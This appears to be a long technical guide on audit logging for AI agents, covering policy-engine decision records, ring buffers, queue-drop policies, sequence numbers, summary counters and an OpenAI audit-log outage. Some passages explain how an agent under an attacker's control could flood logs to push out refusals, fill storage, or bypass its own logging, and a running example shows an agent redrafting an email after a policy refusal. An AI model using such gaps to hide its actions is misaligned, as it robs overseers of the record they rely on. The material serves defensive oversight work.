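|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Identifiers of rules that evaluated successfully, if the rules have them | Risk pattern | Identifiers of matched rules |
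| Policy version | Revision of each policy bundle | Not in the sample responses | No field |
| Input | In full, unless masked | Full arguments | No field for arguments |
| Part that matched | No field | Short description | Only a reason in words |
| Decision | The answer returned | Allow, block or pending | Allow, deny or require approval |
| Enforced | No field | Not in the sample responses | A flag for dry runs |

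Open Policy Agent records the input and the policy revision, so someone can recheck a decision. It has no field for what the calling program did with the answer, so an auditor needs the harness's log to confirm that a refusal took effect.

In the published code for Aegis, which is a simplified version, only a policy violation can cause a block. Yet the sample responses for blocked calls list the risk patterns without naming a policy. An auditor could see from such a response that the call contained a database attack, but not which of the company's rules caused the block.

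Open Policy Agent also lets a company remove passwords and other sensitive fields before the log leaves the machine. The log entry lists the fields that the engine erased or replaced, so an auditor can see that a request contained a password without seeing the password.

Whole decisions can disappear from the log with less trace. A company can write rules that drop decisions, and one example in the documentation drops every approved request of a certain kind. A company can also set a limit on decisions per second, above which the engine discards entries. In a log with those settings, a missing entry could mean that nobody made a request, that the engine approved one, or that the engine discarded the entry because the rate was over the limit.

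### When only findings reach the central log

Superagent runs its checks on the machine where the agent works. By default it sends only findings, enforcement decisions and the client's health to the central service, and the full stream of events stays on the machine. This design sends much less data and keeps an employer from collecting every file that a programmer's agent opens.

In the example run, a central log of this kind would contain the refusal in event 4, and also the hold in event 5 if that counted as a finding. It would not contain the query in event 3, so an investigator couldn't see which customer data the agent had before it wrote the email. The findings include only redacted evidence.

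The record is most misleading when a rule fails to match. Suppose the company had only mail-04 and the second draft got past it. The central log would contain only one blocked email, just as it would if the agent had given up after the refusal. To tell these cases apart, the investigator would need the machine, but by then someone may have wiped it, or it may have been a temporary cloud machine that no longer exists.

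The investigator also needs to know which rules that machine was running. Superagent assigns rules to groups of machines, and a machine in several groups runs the rules of all of them. A machine that receives an invalid update rejects it and keeps the last set of rules that worked. This is sensible, but the central list can then differ from the rules in force. The regular health signal doesn't prove that monitoring is active, because it comes from the program that delivers the records, which can keep running after someone removes the monitoring hooks.

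As a better compromise, each machine could send a short entry for every checked action, with the active rule versions and a fingerprint of the input. The full text could stay on the machine for a fixed period. An investigator would then at least know that the second email existed and when the machine had checked it.

### Running new rules over old records

After the complaint, the company might write a new rule, mail-10, that also recognizes account numbers spelled out in words. The company would then want to check whether earlier emails had the same problem. Superagent has a scan that applies a machine's current rules to material already on it. The scan must run there because the central service never received the full events.

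A log of matches alone is nearly useless for this, because a new rule is meant to catch actions the old rules missed, and the log leaves those out. The company needs the inputs of the emails it allowed.

The log has to keep the full text of each input, as the engine received it, because nobody can search a fingerprint for account numbers. If someone has erased the field that the new rule checks, the company can't tell whether the rule matches that email. The company also needs any outside information the rule used, as it was at the time. Rule mail-02 looks up the recipient in the customer list, and a person who is on the list today may not have been on it in September.

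Open Policy Agent's log entries have a field that can store the results of functions whose answers may change, such as a request to another server, so that someone can replay the decision later. If an entry is too large to upload, the engine drops this field and keeps the rest, including the decision, but replaying that decision may then give a different answer.

Some checks can't be replayed exactly even with all of this. AgentBouncer, for example, uses a language model to decide on some requests, and the model may give a different answer the second time. The company would have to store the model version and the full prompt, and treat the new answer as a second opinion.

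Replaying the old rules can also reveal errors. If applying policy version 12 to the stored input of event 4 doesn't produce a refusal, then the log, the engine or the stored policy is wrong. Replay requires the text of every past policy version. Microsoft's specification describes a related tool, the "decision bill of materials", which assembles the background of a past decision from several logs. It looks up the policies that were active at the time and marks each item as observed or inferred. It also scores completeness as the share of five required items that it found. A report could therefore score 0.8 without the list of evaluated rules, even though an auditor of the decision needs that list most.

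A match under a new rule is not a violation, because the rule did not exist when the agent acted. The result also doesn't show how the run would have ended with the rule in force. If mail-10 had refused the second draft, the agent might have written a third, and the log contains no information about that draft. If a new rule isn't urgent, a team can instead use AWS's log-only policies to run it on live requests for a few weeks before enforcing it. This doesn't show which past emails the rule would have matched, but it tests the rule on exactly the input it will receive in use.

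### Whether blocking makes the record unnecessary

Some people would rather put the effort into blocking, arguing that refusing an email prevents harm that even a perfect log could only describe afterwards. They are right that a working block is more useful than a record when an action is irreversible, such as a payment to a stranger.

The test results for Aegis in the first section suggest that blocking is practical. The 48 attacks it stopped were 11 database attacks, 11 prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), 8 attacks on the command line, 7 on file paths, 6 attempts to read sensitive files, 3 attacks hidden in deeply nested arguments and 2 attempts to send data out. Aegis raised false alarms on 6 of the 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, 99% of which took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.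 One figure in the paper gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

Yuan and colleagues tested their own tool, Aegis, on attacks they had selected from documented techniques. The patterns in Aegis target the same kinds of technique, so a perfect score shows mainly that the patterns work as intended. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. *Governed MCP* reports a much lower score for its pattern filter, which alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts in another benchmark. The two tests are too different to rank the tools, but they show how much such a score depends on the choice of attacks. Yuan and colleagues also measured the delay on a local installation, and a gateway elsewhere on the network would add to it.

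The false alarms show why a blocker needs to record which pattern each call matched. All six came from legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, which one of the patterns treats as a sign of attack. A company whose calls resembled the test set would get about 120 false alarms in 10,000 calls. If each record included the matched pattern, staff could trace the alarms to that one cause and make an exception, instead of knowing only that the agent sometimes fails.

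Nian and colleagues, two of whom also developed Aegis, argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and a human override still needs a known origin. They add that a gateway produces this evidence as a by-product of blocking. Aegis does, but not all blockers do. Nian and colleagues themselves report that two other enforcement tools, AgentSpec and AGrail, keep the history of a run only in memory and leave no durable audit record.

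The example run is the best answer to the objection, because the block worked in event 4 and the customer still received an email that led to a complaint. A rule engine stops only what its rules describe, and a person can release what it holds. The company then needs the records of both drafts to find out whether the rule, the agent or the approver was at fault.

Blocking and recording conflict when the engine can't write its record. The logging example for ai-tool-guard prints an error and lets the application continue, and under Microsoft's specification, audit capture must not delay a decision. Both keep the agent working, but an action can go ahead without leaving an entry. That is probably acceptable for reading a file. Before sending customer data or making a payment, the harness should wait until the record is safely stored, and refuse the action if the record can't be stored.

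## Buffers that keep only the most recent events

A harness that can't wait for a disk or a network after every event usually keeps new events in memory, and another part of the program stores them later. Memory is limited, so the harness needs a rule for what to discard. A common rule is to discard the oldest event. A ring buffer has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new event overwrites the oldest.

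### How a ring buffer works

```
slots = array of N empty places
next  = 0                      # place for the next event
count = 0                      # events now in the buffer

record(event):
    slots[next] = event        # overwrites the oldest event if full
    next  = (next + 1) mod N   # after the last place, back to place 0
    count = min(count + 1, N)

read():                        # oldest first
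    first = (next - count) mod N
    return count events, starting at slots[first] and wrapping at N
```

Writing a new event removes the old one, so deletion needs no separate step. The ten-millionth event therefore takes as long to write as the tenth. Memory use doesn't grow either, provided that entries have a maximum size. Without a limit, one slot could hold a single line and another an email containing a long document.

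Another reason to use a ring buffer is that recent events are already in memory when an alarm goes off. For example, ai-tool-guard keeps each session's denials in memory and raises an alert when there are three within 60 seconds. Its documentation calls this store a ring buffer, but the code removes denials by age and sets no limit on their number. The store therefore covers a fixed period however much memory that takes, whereas a true ring buffer stays within a fixed amount of memory and may drop events from that period.

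Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presented the toolkit in April as open-source runtime security for agents. The toolkit has two buffers that keep only the most recent events. According to Microsoft's audit specification, one is a "flight recorder" of recent agent activity. The other is the history of the event bus, the channel that carries event notifications between parts of the toolkit, and it holds 100,000 events by default.

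With only four slots, the example run fills the buffer like this:

| After event | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (refusal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 (held attempt) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 (approval) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 (sending) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 (end of run) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The refusal is still in the buffer when the email goes out, but an entry that records only the end of the run later overwrites it. An auditor then sees an email that needed approval, the approval and the sending, the same entries that any ordinary customer email would produce. If the entry for event 5 has the "retry of" field from the previous section, the auditor can tell that there was an earlier attempt, but not what it contained or why the rule engine refused it.

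The buffer has also dropped the query in event 3. The mail agent is allowed to read customer files and to send email, so only the combination could look suspicious. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit does not connect individually allowed actions that together form a malicious workflow. Someone has to look for such a pattern in the stored events, and can't find it if half of it is missing.

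### How far back a buffer reaches

If events arrive at a steady rate, the period that a full buffer covers is

```
time window = capacity / event rate
```

Microsoft's specification requires the toolkit's event processor, which sends events to outside systems, to handle at least 10,000 events a second. If events reached the event bus at the same rate, its 100,000 places would cover ten seconds. This is a peak load, and most companies would see a much longer window:

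| Events per second | Window of a 100,000-event buffer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 50 | 33 minutes |
| 1 | 28 hours |

The customer complained the next day. The refusal would still be in the buffer only if the bus had received about one event a second or fewer from all the agents sharing it. Bursts of activity also shorten the window, and they are common when something is going wrong. A company should calculate the capacity from its peak rate and the time it needs to notice a problem. To cover a full day at 50 events a second, the buffer would need to hold 4.32 million events, or about 4.3 gigabytes at one kilobyte per event. A restart would still empty a buffer held only in memory. Ring buffers are useful for alarms that go off within seconds or minutes, but complaints usually take longer.

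A search can miss events that are in storage if its time window is too short. To reconstruct a decision, the toolkit by default looks for audit events within five seconds of it. In the example, the check of the second draft came 18.5 seconds after the refusal, so a default search around that check would miss both the refusal and the later approval.

### Choosing what to lose when a queue is full

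The event processor uses a queue, which differs from the history on the event bus because a background thread keeps removing events to export them. Nothing is lost as long as events leave the queue as fast as they arrive. If they don't, the queue fills up and the program has to follow some policy. Suppose that the example run starts with an empty four-place queue and that exporting has stopped:

| Policy | What remains of the run | Drawback |
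|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest event | Events 5 to 8 | The refusal is missing |
| Drop the newest event | Events 1 to 4 | The run seems to end with the refusal, although the email went out |
| Block the agent | Events 1 to 4, with the agent waiting before event 5 | No work gets done until exporting resumes |
| Spill to disk | All eight events | The disk can fill up or fail |

Dropping the newest events would leave a badly misleading record of what the customer received, but the mail provider's log would expose that error. No outside service has a record of the refusal. Neither policy does well here, since dropping the newest events also loses the approval. A company that must drop something should consider which events it could recover from someone else.

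Microsoft's specification sets a default queue size of 1,024 events. The background thread exports batches of up to 100, either every two seconds or as soon as 100 events are waiting. When the queue is full, the processor must drop the oldest event and must not make the caller wait.

A draft proposal for the same toolkit, *Governance Event Sink SPI*, would let the policy for full queues depend on where the events are going. Queues for audit stores and security monitoring would block the agent when full. Queues for debugging and general observability would drop the oldest events and report the loss. If a network failure outlasted the retries, the exporter would write events to the local disk and send them after the connection returned. This is a better design, because losing an approval is much more serious than losing a debugging message. According to the proposal, the local copy would still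 be lost if the whole machine were.

### What a 60-second pause loses

The toolkit's exporter has a circuit breaker that pauses export attempts for 60 seconds after five consecutive failures. At 50 events a second, 3,000 events arrive during the pause. Microsoft's specification can be read in two ways about what happens to these events, and the number lost depends on which reading is correct.

On the first reading, events stay in the queue. If the queue was empty at the start, it keeps the last 1,024 events, which cover only about the last 20 seconds of the pause, and loses the other 1,976. On the second reading, the thread keeps removing batches from the queue and discards them for the failing destination, so that destination misses all 3,000 events.

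The design documents support the second reading. Microsoft's *ADR-0020*, which records the decision to use circuit breakers, gives each destination its own breaker and says that healthy destinations continue to receive events unaffected. But *ADR-0019*, which covers the design of the exporter, describes one queue and sends the same batches to every destination. To keep the healthy destinations supplied, the thread must keep emptying that queue, and neither document mentions storing the batches that a failing destination misses. The specification also defines a result code for events that a destination drops on purpose, and gives an open circuit breaker as the example. These documents don't prove what the code does, but a developer could test it by connecting one working and one broken destination and comparing what they receive.

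If the second reading is right, more than 3,000 events can be lost. The five batches that failed before the pause could contain another 500 events, and the specification allows but does not require the exporter to retry them. The queue might never fill, and if it doesn't, a counter of events dropped from a full queue would stay at zero.

Events can also be lost before the pause. Microsoft estimates that the breaker bypasses a failing destination within ten seconds, which assumes that each call fails quickly. If each call hangs until its ten-second timeout and the thread waits for it, five failures take 50 seconds. In that time, 2,500 events arrive, the thread removes at most 500, and the queue has room for 1,024. At least 976 events are therefore lost before they reach any destination, including the healthy ones.

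Other designs avoid some of this loss. NetApp's published event-handling code includes a circuit breaker that, according to a code comment, "never drops events" in its current implementation. It waits and retries, so something upstream must have room for the events that pile up. The toolkit proposal would give each destination a queue that holds 10,000 events by default. At 50 events a second, that queue would take 200 seconds to fill, so it could absorb the 60-second pause without losing any.

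### Complete capture without blocking

Microsoft's specification requires the toolkit to capture every governance-relevant event without blocking the critical path of a decision. The toolkit can do both while storage keeps up. If storage stays slower than the agents for long enough, any finite buffer fills up. The system must then either lose events or make the agents wait, and under the specification it loses events.

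Microsoft considers it acceptable for the exporter to drop events under extreme load because "the audit log is the source of truth". The toolkit writes this log separately, so an event that never reaches an outside monitoring system may still be in the log. The losses calculated above are from the exported stream and do not by themselves show that the audit log is incomplete.

The specification doesn't guarantee a complete audit log either. The component that writes entries to storage must not raise an error to the code that called it. It has to handle failures internally, and the developer decides whether to log them, count them or retry. If the disk is full, the code about to send the email may therefore get no sign that the entry is missing. The specification also says that no action can be authorized without audit capture. That can be true only if "capture" means creating an entry, because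 the design doesn't make the action wait until the entry is stored.

The toolkit achieves complete capture only when its storage works. A company that relies on it should fill the disk or disconnect the log server during a trial run to test what happens when storage fails.

*entelix-agents 0.6.0*, a library for running agents, discards every event unless the developer configures a destination. It produces only one debugging message, when it discards the first event. According to the code comments, someone can set up monitoring, forget to attach the agent to it, and never see an alert because no data arrives.

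### Whether an agent that cannot log should stop

As argued in the previous section, the harness should store the record before the agent makes a payment or emails customer data, and refuse the action if it can't. A stricter rule would stop the agent altogether whenever logging fails.

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) explains that the toolkit's policy engine denies an action if the check itself fails, because otherwise an attacker who could cause errors could get past every control. The same reasoning is one argument for stopping an agent when its log fails. If the agent keeps working, an attacker who can fill the disk or overload the log server can use it without leaving a record. The company might also benefit from the missing evidence, so an outsider has reason to distrust a log that failed at a convenient moment.

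In *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato calls for an audit stream that is "non-suppressible" and survives adversarial conditions. An agent that keeps running after the stream fails would not meet that standard, because a deliberate outage would suppress the record as effectively as deleting it. An editable log is weaker evidence, but an investigator can still compare it with other records, such as the mail provider's, so Sato goes too far in calling an ordinary log file legally worthless.

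The main argument against stopping is that the logging system can then halt everything else. An attacker could shut down every agent in the company by filling the disk. Ordinary faults would do the same, and staff who had lost a day's work to a broken log server might turn the requirement off. Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm. If an agent stops after charging a customer but before placing the order, the result is worse than a completed order with an incomplete log.

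A blocking policy causes little delay during a short outage. At 50 events a second, the toolkit's queue of 1,024 would take about 20 seconds to fill, so a 60-second outage would delay the agents by about 40 seconds. In the example run, the second draft had already waited about two and a half minutes between the policy check and being sent. Another 40 seconds would hardly matter to that customer, though it would matter for an agent that answers the telephone.

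A longer outage requires local storage. An hour at 50 events a second produces 180,000 events, about 180 megabytes at one kilobyte each, so an agent with a working disk shouldn't have to stop because the network fails. If the disk fails too, the agent could still read and prepare drafts, but it should not start anything that changes an outside system. The harness should check that it can record events before the first such step of a task, so that it doesn't abandon the task in the middle.

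The *Governance Event Sink SPI* proposal comes close to this. It lets a company name the kinds of log destination that must be available, and the toolkit does not start without them. If a destination fails during a run, the company's policy determines whether the agent stops, continues with reduced functions or only raises an alert. That flexibility is reasonable, but a company that chooses only an alert should not claim that its log is complete.

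### How trivial events push out important ones

A ring buffer with N places loses a refusal after N more events, however unimportant they are. This can happen without an attacker. Aegis, for example, repeatedly checks whether someone has decided on a held call. If a harness recorded each check as an event, one held email could produce 150 events, and a four-place buffer would lose the refusal in event 4 within seconds.

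An agent under an attacker's control could do this on purpose by making thousands of harmless calls after the one that matters. Microsoft's specification describes this threat as generating events to exhaust storage or "mask real events". Its defenses include bounded queues that drop the oldest event, which protect memory but make masking easier, because each harmless event added to a full queue removes an older one. The specification also recommends limiting how fast clients may submit entries. This helps if each agent has its own limit, but a shared limit could reject another agent's refusals along with the attacker's events.

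One remedy is to keep separate buffers for events of different importance. If three of the example's four slots were reserved for policy decisions and approvals and one for everything else, the buffers would end up holding events 4, 5, 6 and 8. They would keep the refusal and lose event 7, the sending, which is a good trade because the provider has its own record of it. File reads could no longer push out a refusal, but many deliberately triggered refusals still could. Separate buffers for each run or session, like those in ai-tool-guard, at least stop one run from pushing out another's events.

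Sorting by severity works only if the labels are right. In Microsoft's event format, severity is optional and defaults to "info", the lowest level. If a developer forgets to set it, a refusal goes into the same buffer as routine reads. The format does require the kind of event, so sorting by kind is safer.

The harness can also pin certain events so that new events cannot overwrite them. With refusals and approvals pinned, the four-slot buffer ends with events 4, 6, 7 and 8. The held attempt is gone, but event 7 still contains its text because the agent sent that draft unchanged. This is the most useful set of four in the example. But pinning complicates the algorithm, because the code has to find the oldest event that isn't pinned. Pinning also needs a limit and somewhere to put the excess, since enough refusals would fill every slot with pinned events.

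The harness can also save the buffer's contents to disk whenever a rule matches. At the refusal, it saves events 1 to 4 from the four slots, which later fill with events 5 to 8, so nothing is lost. The second draft also matches a rule, so the harness should save only events it hasn't already saved. Otherwise, repeated matches would fill the disk with copies of the same events. However, a problem that no rule recognizes doesn't trigger a save, and such problems are often the ones that lead to an investigation.

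The most reliable remedy is to write every event to durable storage and use the ring buffer only for quick access to the latest ones. ai-tool-guard's example appends every policy decision to a file and uses its buffer of recent denials only to raise alerts. axiastudio's *RFC-0009*, a design for an agent library, keeps a complete record of the run for auditing and derives smaller events from it for monitoring systems. If one of those systems fails, the events can be derived again from the full record.

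Events can still be lost before they reach the durable store. The toolkit exports events every two seconds, so at 50 events a second, up to 100 can be waiting in the export queue and would be lost in a crash. Refusals and approvals therefore need the same direct write to durable storage as payments, and only less important events should wait in memory.

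## Summary counters and sequence numbers

A summary counter is a running total that the system stores separately from the events it counts. It takes up a few bytes however many events it covers, and overwriting an event doesn't change it. In the four-slot buffer, the entry for the end of the run overwrites the refusal in event 4. If the harness also keeps a counter of refusals, an auditor can still learn that the run contained a refusal.

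In the example run, the rule engine refused the first draft under mail-04 and held the second under mail-02. The counter shows both decisions, but the buffer contains only the hold. An auditor who sees "mail-04: 1 refusal" knows to ask about an earlier draft, but the counter doesn't contain that draft's text or show whether the refusal came before the email went out. Storing the sequence number of the latest match next to each total would at least show that order.

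The company also has to define what it counts. The first draft matched mail-02 as well, so the count is two if it includes only deciding rules and three if it includes all matches.

### The balance of counts

Every event that the system creates has to end up somewhere, so these totals should agree:

```
events created = stored + overwritten + dropped + still queued
```

"Stored" means someone can still read the event, in the buffer or on disk. For the example run with four slots, the balance is 8 = 4 + 4 + 0 + 0. Each event should appear in exactly one total at a time, but an event moving from the queue to the disk can briefly appear in both totals or in neither, so the check works best when the agents are idle. If events go to several destinations, each destination needs its own balance.

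The balance is most useful when events are lost at a point that has no counter. For example, during the 60-second export pause from the previous section, the exporter may discard 3,000 events without raising the full-queue counter. The balance for the failing destination would then show 3,000 events that were created but not counted as stored, overwritten, dropped or queued.

Microsoft's specification requires metrics for entries written, entries dropped because the queue was full, and the current queue length. It doesn't require a metric for events created, so an operator can't use the required metrics alone to check whether every event was written, dropped or is still queued. The toolkit's central log collector returns a summary that doesn't include dropped events.

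A framework can also guarantee part of the balance by design. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves for one agent framework that each step the framework rules on adds exactly one log entry, and that no other step adds any. The proof covers only the program's formal rules, so a disk failure could still destroy an entry.

### What a run summary should contain

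With made-up values, a summary of the example run could look like this:

```
run                     run-4183
first sequence number   1
last sequence number    8
events created          8
stored                  4 (numbers 5 to 8)
overwritten             4
dropped                 0
still queued            0
by type                 start 1, request 1, tool call 3,
                        approval 1, execution after approval 1, end 1
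by tool                 database query 1 call, send_email 2 calls
by rule and decision    mail-04: 1 refusal; mail-02: 1 hold
errors                  tools 0, rule engine 0
end marker              run completed, event 8
```

Comparing the totals can reveal a problem even after every event record is gone. Here the totals are one hold, one approval and one delayed execution. Two delayed executions with one approval would need an explanation, although some companies let a single approval cover a batch of emails.

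The log needs an end marker because losing the last event leaves no gap in the sequence numbers. Without a marker, if the log stops at event 7, the auditor can't tell whether the run ended there, the harness crashed or an entry was lost. An end marker with the final sequence number lets the auditor check whether event 7 was the last. If no marker arrives within a set time, the component that collects the events should record that it is missing.

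Sato's draft requires the component that enforces policy to produce and sign a summary automatically when a session closes.

### Restarts and retries

If a harness keeps its event counter only in memory and restarts after event 5, the next event gets number 1 again. After three more events, the log contains the numbers 1 to 5 followed by 1 to 3, and the summary shows three events created instead of eight. Giving each start of the harness its own identifier prevents this confusion, because each number then applies only within one start.

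The harness could instead save the counter to disk. To avoid a write for every event, it can reserve numbers in blocks, for example by saving "1,000" before it uses the numbers 1 to 1,000. After a crash it continues at 1,001. This leaves a gap of unused numbers, which nobody can tell from numbers whose events the crash destroyed. The harness should therefore log the restart and the abandoned block, or staff will learn to ignore gap alarms. The August 2026 revision of Sato's draft added guidance against false alarms in gap detection because too many of them wear out the people who receive them.

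Retries can make totals too high. Microsoft's specification lets the exporter resend a batch after a failure. If the destination stored a batch of 100 events but its reply was lost, a simple count after the resend gives 200. Duplicates can also hide a loss. If one batch arrives twice and another of the same size never arrives, the sent and received totals still match.

The destination should therefore count distinct events, which it can do if each event keeps its identifier when the exporter resends it. Microsoft's central collector makes this difficult because it assigns the identifier when an entry arrives, and the request has no dedicated field for the sender's own identifier. A resent entry gets a new identifier and looks like a second action. A company can avoid this by putting its own identifier in the free-form data field. The agent's second attempt in event 5, however, is a new event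 and needs its own number.

### Who should keep the count

A component that both stores events and reports their total will usually count only the events it stored. For example, the sample compliance report in Microsoft's tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance* uses the number of log entries as its total. If half the events never reached the log, the report would show half the true total, with no sign that any were missing.

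It works better if the rule engine or gateway counts each event before passing it on, the store counts what it receives, and another program compares the two counts. A fault in the store then leaves the first count intact.

The comparison is stronger if someone outside the agent's team keeps one of the counts. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log shows three external emails with attachments and the mail gateway shows four. The log could have lost an entry, the agent could have bypassed its own logging, or an employee could have sent the extra email from the agent's account, and the counts alone don't show which happened.

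Zhao also cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues on logs that a harness keeps about itself. Their test log was a hash chain, in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. Checking the chain revealed none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, whereas a log outside the harness revealed all 28. The sample is small, but the result for omissions is expected, because the chain stays intact when the harness never logs an event.

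### Why random identifiers do not reveal gaps

Suppose the entry for event 4 is missing from an otherwise complete log of the example run. The other seven entries could carry either of these sets of labels:

```
sequence numbers      1     2     3     5     6     7     8
random identifiers    9c1e  40b7  e2d3  17fa  b865  5a0c  d94f
```

The first row has an obvious gap. If there are no duplicates, the number of missing entries is last − first + 1 − entries present, which here is 8 − 1 + 1 − 7 = 1. The second row looks just like a complete log of seven events. Random identifiers are good for recognizing duplicates, but a reader can't predict the next identifier from the previous ones, and so can't tell that an entry is missing.

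The program that creates an event has to number it before it enters any queue. If the store numbered events on arrival, the seven surviving events would be numbered 1 to 7 and the gap in the numbers would disappear. When several programs write to one log, each can keep its own sequence so that they don't have to coordinate on every number.

Microsoft's specification lists gap detection through "sequential entry IDs and turn counters" among its defenses against agents that act without leaving audit entries, but its entry IDs aren't sequential. Each is the prefix "audit_" followed by 16 characters of a random identifier. The turn counter rises by one with each recorded file change and restarts every session. It doesn't advance when an agent sends an email or when the toolkit fails to capture a file change, so neither event would leave a gap in the numbering.

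The toolkit's hash chain partly makes up for this, because removing a stored entry from the middle would break the chain. But it can't reveal an event that never reached the chain, which is the threat the specification addresses.

Microsoft has apparently not corrected the error. The specification's revision history lists only the 1.0 draft, and Microsoft's *Changelog* for the toolkit contains only a notice that documentation is coming soon. The planned version 1.1 would make each entry's fingerprint cover more fields, but Microsoft announces no change to the identifiers. The tutorial also describes the entry identifier as unique and random. A simple fix would be to require a whole-number field that the sender fills in.

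### How OpenAI lost three months of audit events

OpenAI's API Platform, which lets companies use its models in their own software, has an audit log of administrative actions such as creating or deleting an API key (the credential a program uses to gain access). OpenAI (2026) described how part of this log went missing.

In November 2025, OpenAI split a large service into smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a correct value for an environment variable it needed to publish audit events. It kept working but dropped the events.

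OpenAI's alerting should have caught the failure, but a second, unrelated fault in the publishing path had disrupted the monitoring. OpenAI also had no alert for a drop in the number of audit events. The loss therefore continued until a customer reported it.

OpenAI opened an incident on February 19, 2026, at 16:47 Pacific time. Engineers found error logs showing that the service could not write to Kafka, the system that carries the events, and traced the failure to the missing setting. They deployed the fix at 19:04, about three months after the migration.

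Recovering the data was harder. The outage affected 18 event types, including the creation, change and deletion of API keys, service accounts, projects and users. On February 20, OpenAI asked Microsoft Azure for detailed records of database changes, but Azure had none available. OpenAI's own change records were incomplete, and two days later OpenAI began to rebuild what it could from other data.

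The rebuilt entries lack the actor field, which would have identified the user or API key behind each action and, for browser sessions, the IP address. OpenAI says those details are lost. For six types of update, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If an administrator changed a project's settings five times, the restored log shows one change, so any count of updates from that period is a minimum.

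The gap mattered to anyone investigating a missing key. In *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users reported that keys had vanished, and others advised them to check the audit log. One reply pointed out that OpenAI had just announced a bug in that log. Nobody has shown that the outage was connected to the vanished keys, but while it lasted, users could not treat a missing deletion entry as evidence that a key had not been deleted.

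Sequence numbers alone might not have revealed the problem. If the service had numbered its events and none got through, no later number would have arrived to show a gap. Comparing the number of administrative changes made with the number of audit events published would have revealed it, provided the two counts did not depend on the same broken path. A regular test would also have worked, such as creating and deleting a dummy key every hour and checking that both entries appear.

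OpenAI has since made publishing errors visible in its metrics and begun monitoring each type of event separately for unexpected drops. This is sensible because a drop in one type can be hidden in the total. The dummy test is still useful for rare events, such as a change to an organization's settings, because a day with none is normal. OpenAI is also adding the actor's details to its database as a second source.

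### Scores that stay high when logging fails

Microsoft's toolkit condenses compliance into a score from 0 to 100, based on the number of controls (specific requirements from a law or standard) that nobody violated during the period. A control counts as violated if at least one recorded violation refers to it. For a company with 20 controls, this can produce the following results:

| What happened during the month | Score |
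|---|---|
| One minor violation of one control | 95 |
| 10,000 serious violations of the same control | 95 |
| The same 10,000 violations, none of them recorded | 100 |

The score ignores both the severity and the number of violations. It also rises when logging fails, because the toolkit assesses compliance from audit entries. Microsoft requires the full report to list the violations, so a careful reader could tell the first two months apart, but someone who sees only the dashboard score could not. Even the full report would miss the third month.

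The toolkit also has a command that checks coverage of ten security risks and, according to the tutorial, fails if a control is missing. In the tutorial's sample output, it reports "10/10 (100%)" and marks "Insufficient Logging" as covered because the audit component is present. This result is no evidence that logging works, because a component can be present and still fail to record events, for example when the disk is full.

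Averages can mislead in a similar way. Zhao describes a benchmark for detecting agents with more privileges than they need. Scores range from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of them, it did slightly worse than flagging everything.

A company that wants a single score should publish it only when the counts balance. Otherwise, the dashboard should show "not assessable" for every control that depends on the missing events. The dashboard should show the number of violations and the most serious one next to the score, which would let readers immediately tell apart the first two months in the table.

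## What can be concluded from a partial log

An auditor whose counts don't balance still has to work with the events that are left. At the end of the example run, the four-slot buffer contains the held attempt, the approval, the sending and the end of the run (events 5 to 8). These entries show that a person approved the email, but not whether that person knew the rule engine had refused an earlier draft.

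### How events go missing

| What happened to the event | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still conclude | Marker that would reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never captured | No entry of this type in any run | Anything that doesn't depend on this type of event | A published list of the event types that the log covers |
| Switched off | Entries of this type stop at some point | Anything about the time before that point | An entry for each change of settings |
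| Sampled out | A thinner log that may look complete | Facts about the events kept, and estimated rates | The sampling rate and method |
| Dropped from a full queue | A hole in the sequence numbers, if there are any | Facts about the events on either side | A count of drops, with the range of numbers lost |
| Overwritten | A log that starts late | Facts about the latest events | The first surviving number and a count of overwritten events |
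| Cut off mid-entry | Text that stops, perhaps at a plausible place | Facts from the fields before the cut | The original length of each field |
| Redacted | An empty or replaced field | That the event occurred | A list of the erased fields |
| Expired | Nothing before a certain date | Facts about later events, and any saved totals | A deletion entry with the range and the retention rule |
| Separated from its run | An email or document with no link to a log | What the text contains | The run's identifier inside the output |
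| Held by another party | A request and a reply | What the company asked for and what answer it received | The other party's reference number |

Why information is missing from a log tells the auditor where to look for a copy. An overwritten refusal may still exist in an exported stream, and the original of a redacted email may be in a store with tighter access. If nobody captured the event, there is no copy to find.

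The conclusions a sampled log can support depend on whether the company samples whole runs or individual events. Suppose it keeps complete records of a random 10% of its runs. If 300 kept runs contain no unapproved email, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all runs contain one. But there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the run the customer complained about. If it instead keeps a random 10% of individual events, the log will be missing the approval for about nine in ten of the sent emails it records, even if a person approved every one.

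A truncated entry can be more misleading than a missing one. In event 4, the account number was at characters 212 to 219 of the draft. If the harness stored only the first 200 characters, anyone who ran the old rule over the stored text would find no match and might conclude that the refusal was an error. If the entry also recorded the draft's original length, they would know the text was incomplete.

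A record can also be intact but inaccessible. Nian and colleagues give the example of someone forwarding an agent's output into a ticketing system, which strips the data about the run. They also describe deployments in which several vendors each hold part of the trace. They say it is an open problem how those vendors could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole trace.

### When silence is evidence

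If a log contains no refusal, either there was none or nobody recorded it. Garg, Jia and Datta's *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) distinguishes these cases by giving every fact one of three values: true, false or unknown. If a moment doesn't appear in the log, the claim that it existed is normally unknown, and counts as false only when it is certain that the moment never existed.

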